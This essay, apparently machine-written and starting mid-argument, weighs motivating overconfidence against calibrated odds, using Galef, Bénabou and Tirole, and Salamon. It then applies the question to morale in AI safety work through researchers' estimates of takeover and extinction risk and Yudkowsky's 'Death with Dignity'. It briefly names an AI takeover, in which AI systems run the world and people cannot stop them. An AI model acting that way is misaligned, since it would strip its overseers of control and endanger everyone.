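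More persistence could still help where success takes many attempts. Taylor and Brown thought that illusions could become self-fulfilling by making people try harder when the odds are poor, and that this would help people more often than giving up would. They admitted in a footnote that people sometimes persist at impossible tasks, and that the evidence was mixed on whether self-enhancers do this more often.

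A simple formula shows what is at stake. Suppose the chance of success is

*p* = 0.10 + *k* × *c*,

where *c* is the person's confidence, from 0 to 1, and *k* measures how strongly confidence affects the result. A calibrated person's confidence equals their actual chance, which gives *p* = 0.10/(1 − *k*). If *k* is 0.3, the calibrated person has a chance of about 14%, while someone who is certain of success has a chance of 40%. The certain person is badly wrong but nearly three times as likely to succeed. If *k* is 0.02, the gap is only 10.2% against 12%, and a small error in choosing or funding the project could easily cost more than that.

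So the dispute depends largely on the size of *k*. The four tests in the table give a rough estimate of *k* for short tasks. On average, the optimistic groups expected to score about 19 points more than the pessimistic ones, so a *k* of 0.3 should have raised their scores by nearly six points. The average difference in actual scores was close to zero, with a margin of error of about three points either way.

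However, a ten-question test gives people little opportunity to persist. A founder who keeps a company running for another year gives it more time in which something may go right, so *k* could be larger for a company than for a maths test. Researchers can't easily test this by randomly assigning founders to be certain or doubtful.

Galef would question the formula. If confidence raises the odds only by increasing effort, someone who works just as hard without it has the same 40% chance. Galef cites Musk and Bezos as people who were motivated by the value of their bets.

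Belief can also improve people's odds enough to make optimism accurate. Suppose people who think they will probably succeed at a task work hard and have a 60% chance, while those who expect to fail hold back and have a 10% chance. An optimist who says "60%" and a pessimist who says "10%" are then both calibrated, but the optimist is better off and isn't deceiving themselves. Galef could recommend the higher estimate in such a case, but the example doesn't support being certain of success.

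### Present bias

A subtler argument for overconfidence starts from what economists call present bias, the tendency to give immediate costs and rewards too much weight relative to later ones. This bias particularly discourages long shots, because the work comes first and any reward comes years later.

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole showed in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002) that overconfidence can offset this bias. Suppose a task takes 8 units of effort now and gives a 10% chance of a later reward worth 100 on the same scale. The expected reward is 10, so the task is worth doing. But someone who values later rewards at only 60% of their worth will value it at 6 and not try. They will try only if they believe the chance is above 8/(0.6 × 100), or 13.3%, so overestimating it at 14% would lead them to take a good bet that they would miss if they believed the true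 10%.

Unfortunately, the same illusion affects other decisions. The next table shows what this person does as the true chance varies, with the cost still 8 and the prize still 100.

| True chance | Worth doing? | With accurate beliefs | Believing the chance is twice as high | Believing it is four times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | Declines | Declines | Accepts |
| 10% | Yes | Declines | Accepts | Accepts |
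| 20% | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Multiplying every chance by about 1.67 would cancel the bias. The person would then accept every bet above the true break-even point of 8% and none below it. But the right multiplier depends on how strong the person's bias is, and people can't adjust their illusions that precisely.

Bénabou and Tirole also asked how a rational person could become overconfident. In their model, people who know they will be tempted to give up have a reason to forget discouraging news about their ability, because they will then be more confident when they need to act. But if they know they tend to forget bad news, they also have a reason to distrust their confidence, so the illusion may only partly work.

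Galef, by contrast, uses present bias to argue against self-deception. She told Noahpinion that people overestimate the benefits of self-deception because those benefits are immediate. Someone who decides that their company is certain to succeed feels good at once, while a flaw they missed in their business plan hurts them later. With the same 60% weight, a comforting belief that brings a benefit of 5 now and a harm of 7 later seems worth having, because the harm feels like only 4.2. People with a strong present bias have the most to gain from a well-judged illusion, but they are also the most likely to choose a harmful one.

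Galef still has to explain what will get these people to act. The former graduate student in mathematics who commented on the interview found unlikely gambles dispiriting even when they were worthwhile. Present bias is one possible explanation. Someone can accept that a bet is worth 10 and still feel as though it's worth only 6, so going over the arithmetic again won't help much.

In the example, though, the person is only 2 short, so any immediate reward worth more than 2 would be enough, whether from finishing a milestone or working with friends. Unlike an illusion, this reward won't lead the person into a bad bet, because it is real and counts towards what the bet is worth. This fits Galef's remark that milestones and deadlines drive people on an ordinary working day. The case for a helpful illusion is stronger where early rewards are scarce, as they often are in mathematical research.

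### Responding to setbacks

Even someone who starts with honest odds has to decide how far to lower them after each failure. In *Grit* (2019), the philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul argue that people often give up because they lose confidence that further effort will succeed. They accept that setbacks are evidence against success, but they think the evidence often supports more than one reasonable estimate. Someone pursuing a difficult goal may then require stronger evidence than a detached observer would before lowering their expectations.

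This does not justify ignoring bad news. A novelist whose first book five publishers have rejected may reasonably wait before concluding that she can't write, because publishers also reject good books and five rejections are weak evidence. Waiting would be much harder to defend after 50 rejections of four books. Morton and Paul also say that the right degree of resilience depends on a person's circumstances. Someone who reacts strongly to each failure will often stop too soon in a field where early failures are common even among people who later succeed.

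There is no such room when the probabilities are known. For the person who may or may not have a gift for their work, five failures lowered the honest odds from 10% to about 5%. Someone who still says 10% is overconfident, even if their persistence is admirable. Morton and Paul's argument applies where nobody knows how much a failure should lower the odds, as is usual in a career.

Galef could accept much of this, since an honest forecaster should not overreact to weak evidence either. But she would object when someone holds on to a high estimate because it keeps them going. If many people do this and succeed less often than they predict, they are overconfident as a group, even if each of them could defend their own estimate. An alternative is to stick with a plan for a while and still update the estimate promptly. The novelist could commit to two more years of writing, lower her odds whenever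 the evidence requires it, and decide at the end whether to continue. This would spare her from reconsidering her career after every rejection, though she would have to keep writing on days when her honest estimate was discouraging.

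## Can honest odds sustain people who work on AI safety?

Galef's chapter takes its examples from business and the theatre. Other people applied this kind of thinking to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing great harm. Much of the technical work in the field deals with alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. Several people who have written about morale in AI safety have ties to the Center for Applied Rationality. They include Anna Salamon, who co-founded the center with Galef, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI.

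### Current estimates

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover, he meant that AI systems would run the world and people could not stop them. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. A week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

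In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% (quoted in Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). He considers the risk from existing models low, but he added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

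Others have become more hopeful. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, used to put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 40–50%. In January 2026 he lowered it to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

These estimates cover different events and periods, but they all give the chance of catastrophe, whereas Musk's 10% was the chance that his companies would succeed. A researcher who gives catastrophe a 10% chance sees a 90% chance of avoiding it. On most of these estimates, humanity's survival is not a long shot, but any one person's work is unlikely to make the difference.

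### Changing the odds

Without its founder, a company would not exist, so its chance of success is also the difference the founder makes. AI may turn out well or badly whether or not a particular researcher joins the field. The expected value of joining is therefore roughly

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* − *c*,

where *p*₀ is the chance of a good outcome without this person's work, *p*₁ is the chance with it, *V* is the value of avoiding catastrophe and *c* is what the person gives up. Raising the chance from 10% to 10.1% is worth as much as raising it from 90% to 90.1%. A grim estimate is not in itself a reason to stop, and a hopeful one is not a reason to carry on.

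The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, and he told Transformer that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. His confidence took away his reason to continue, whereas on the self-belief model confidence keeps people working. If he is right about the odds, he used them as Galef recommends when choosing between goals. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, has written that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", which would give people a reason to work on it whether the risk is 10% or 50%.

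Honest odds can also change how people pursue the goal. MIRI spent years on the technical problem of alignment. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote that they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it. Like Archambeau, they kept the goal and looked for a more promising route. Christiano also wants to change what developers do. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he thinks they should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft.

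### Living with failure

The founders Galef describes could live with failure, and Musk hoped another company would continue SpaceX's work if it failed, but nobody would be left to continue AI safety work after human extinction.

The threat of catastrophe matters less than it seems to when someone decides whether to work on AI safety. It would endanger them just as much in any other career, so by joining the field they risk only some years of work and perhaps a better salary elsewhere, which many people can bear to lose. Staying calm about the threat is harder than making that decision. Galef's advice to judge oneself by the quality of one's bets can spare a researcher guilt over a failed project, but it can't make the end of the world acceptable.

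The calculation changes if the work may do harm. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years training models there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Maxwell, he said Anthropic keeps racing because it fears others would build superintelligence less responsibly. For someone who joins a company for that reason, *p*₁ could be lower than *p*₀. Most of the people who would bear the loss never agreed to the bet, as was also the case with FTX.

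### Many projects, one world

A researcher, like a founder, has time for only a few large attempts, but other people are working on the same problem. If 1,000 independent projects each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding something decisive, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A researcher whose project fails can take comfort from this, because the portfolio includes other people's work as well as the researcher's own later attempts.

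The projects may share a weakness, though. If they all depend on one assumption that has an even chance of being true, and each project has a 2 in 1,000 chance of success if the assumption is true and none if it is false, the overall chance of success falls to 43%. The world also gets only one outcome, however many projects there are, so luck does not average out for humanity as it might for a gambler who can keep playing.

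That single outcome also makes it very hard to tell whether anyone's odds are calibrated. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to Hubinger's estimate on the grounds that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. He wants researchers to warn people without giving a number.

Gold is right that nobody can check these estimates in the usual way. If humanity survives the decade, that will favour a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance over one who gave it 50%, but only by a factor of 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5). If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. The estimates can also be unstable, as when Dalrymple's revision cut his odds of extinction about twelvefold.

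But anyone choosing between AI safety and malaria research is acting on some view of the risk, even if they don't put a number on it, and stating that view lets others argue with it. A rough range may be enough to show that the problem deserves attention. The difference one person makes, *p*₁ − *p*₀, is harder to estimate, and researchers get little feedback on that either.

### Tiny chances of huge payoffs

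Expected value reasoning can go badly wrong when the chances are tiny and the prizes enormous. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a huge reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think he is to keep his promise, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

Some arguments for preventing extinction have the same form. If the future could contain 10⁵² people, lowering the risk by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be worth a trillion lives, and supporters of almost any scheme could claim that it would do that much.

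Defenders of AI safety reply that the risk they want to reduce is not tiny and that their argument doesn't depend on such a vast future. Suppose 10,000 people together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each of them lowers it by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people alive today. Each person's share is small because so many people contribute, just as one voter has little chance of deciding an election.

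This reply works only if there is good reason to think that the 10,000 people will have that effect. It doesn't support a scheme just because nobody can prove its chance of success is zero. It also doesn't solve the problem of morale, because someone with a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference will almost certainly never see it happen.

### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky addressed the problem of morale in April 2022, in a post known as "Death with Dignity" that he presented partly as an April Fool's joke. According to Jeffrey Ladish's reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the post argues that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should try to maximise the log odds of its survival by aiming at "dying with dignity".

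The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio,

log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Each doubling of the odds adds one bit, which Yudkowsky counts as a unit of dignity. The next table compares gains in bits with gains in probability.

| Change in the chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
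|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.002% | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 67% | 17 | 1.02 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 1.08 |

Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% earns about as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%, although it adds only a seventeenth as much expected value.

There is a good argument for counting in bits when many contributions build on one another. Suppose survival starts at odds of 1 to 999, and ten projects each double them. The first project adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival, and the tenth adds 17, raising it from 34% to 51%. All ten were equally necessary, and the tenth looks most valuable only because it came last. Counting in bits gives each project equal credit. But if the other nine never happen, the first has only raised the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%.

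The two measures can also lead to different choices. If one plan would certainly give humanity an 8% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give it 1% or 20%, the second is better by expected value because its average chance is 10.5%. The first is better by average log odds, because falling from 8% to 1% loses more bits than rising from 8% to 20% gains.

Yudkowsky accepts that probability is what counts in the long run, but he recommends log odds as a short-term guide while the chances are very low. He seems to have followed probability in his own life. He wrote that he worked hardest when he put the chance of survival at around 50%, where effort changes the probability most. He burned himself out to some degree, and by 2022 he was trying a little less hard.

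"Dignity" is therefore mainly a morale device, though the idea behind it is sound. It differs from self-deception because people can use it without believing anything false about their chances. It also gives them something to achieve now, which the graduate student in mathematics lacked. But nobody can measure bits of dignity, so people can easily credit themselves with more than they have earned.

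In the same post, Yudkowsky warns against a form of wishful thinking that can be mistaken for strategy. Someone may reason that if their plan can't work, everyone will die anyway, so they might as well assume it will work. Yudkowsky replies that people rarely stop at one such assumption. After five, each with a one-in-three chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a 0.4% chance of being real (if the assumptions are independent). Meanwhile, they neglect work that would help in more likely worlds.

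A very low estimate of the chance of survival can be overconfident too. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Ben Garfinkel questioned Yudkowsky's reputation as an exceptionally good forecaster. He thought the near-certainty of doom in "Death with Dignity" was wrong and would be very damaging if many people adopted it. Someone who mistakes a 30% chance of survival for almost none may turn down work that is worth doing.

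One commenter said the post had convinced them to start working on alignment, and another said it had brought them to tears. Ladish wrote that the phrase sounded "demotivating and depressing" to him, though he recognised that other people might differ. His alternative comes from card games, where an "out" is a card that would rescue a losing hand. A player who is behind can plan around drawing that card while knowing that it probably won't come. But card players know which cards would help and roughly how likely they are to draw them. People working on AI safety have to guess at both, so they can easily mistake a comforting assumption for an out.

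### Commitment without a prediction

In *Confidence all the way up*, Soares describes a kind of confidence that doesn't require good odds. He writes that it lets him try new things when uncertainty holds others back, and treat repeated failures as data rather than a reason to feel guilty. He thinks eight of the ten most competent people he has met have something like it. This is weak evidence, since he doesn't say how common it is among less competent people.

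In "Dark Arts of Rationality", a 2014 post on LessWrong, Soares went further and defended deliberately holding some false beliefs to get more done. The danger is that a belief adopted for motivation could also distort planning. A researcher who tells themselves each morning that their method will work still has to judge, a year later, whether to abandon it.

Salamon offers a way to commit fully to a project without a false belief about its odds. In *Believing In* (2024), she distinguishes predicting that something will happen from "believing in" it, which she defines as investing time, effort or other resources in a project because one expects the investment to be worthwhile. Her example is Bob, who is opening a bakery. He is deeply committed and will probably persist through considerable hardship, but he won't be too surprised if the bakery fails.

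Salamon says she had to learn to separate how hard she tried from how likely she thought she was to succeed. She spent about 20 hours playing difficult games, trying as hard as she could to win while knowing she probably wouldn't. At first she found this hard, partly because missing a target hurt her pride. With practice, her effort stopped depending on her forecast.

To tell this kind of leadership from deception, she also suggests asking whether a leader's words would still persuade people who could see the reasoning behind them. "This will probably fail, but it is worth two years of our lives" passes this test. Musk may well have failed it when he promised his staff a fifth and a sixth flight while SpaceX was nearly out of money.

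If other people can learn what Salamon learned, they could work wholeheartedly on something with a 1% chance of success without pretending the odds are better. Her evidence is mostly her own experience, plus similar reports from two people she knows. She says she would like to know how well the method works in teams.

There is also some first-hand evidence from people who work on AI now, but too little to judge morale across the field. Hubinger remains at Anthropic despite his estimate, and Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Coxon, who left, wrote that senior people who sound measured in the press express fear in private. So grim odds don't stop everyone from working on AI, but colleagues, salaries or interest in the problem may also keep these people going. And those who lost heart and left quietly are less likely to give lectures or interviews about it.
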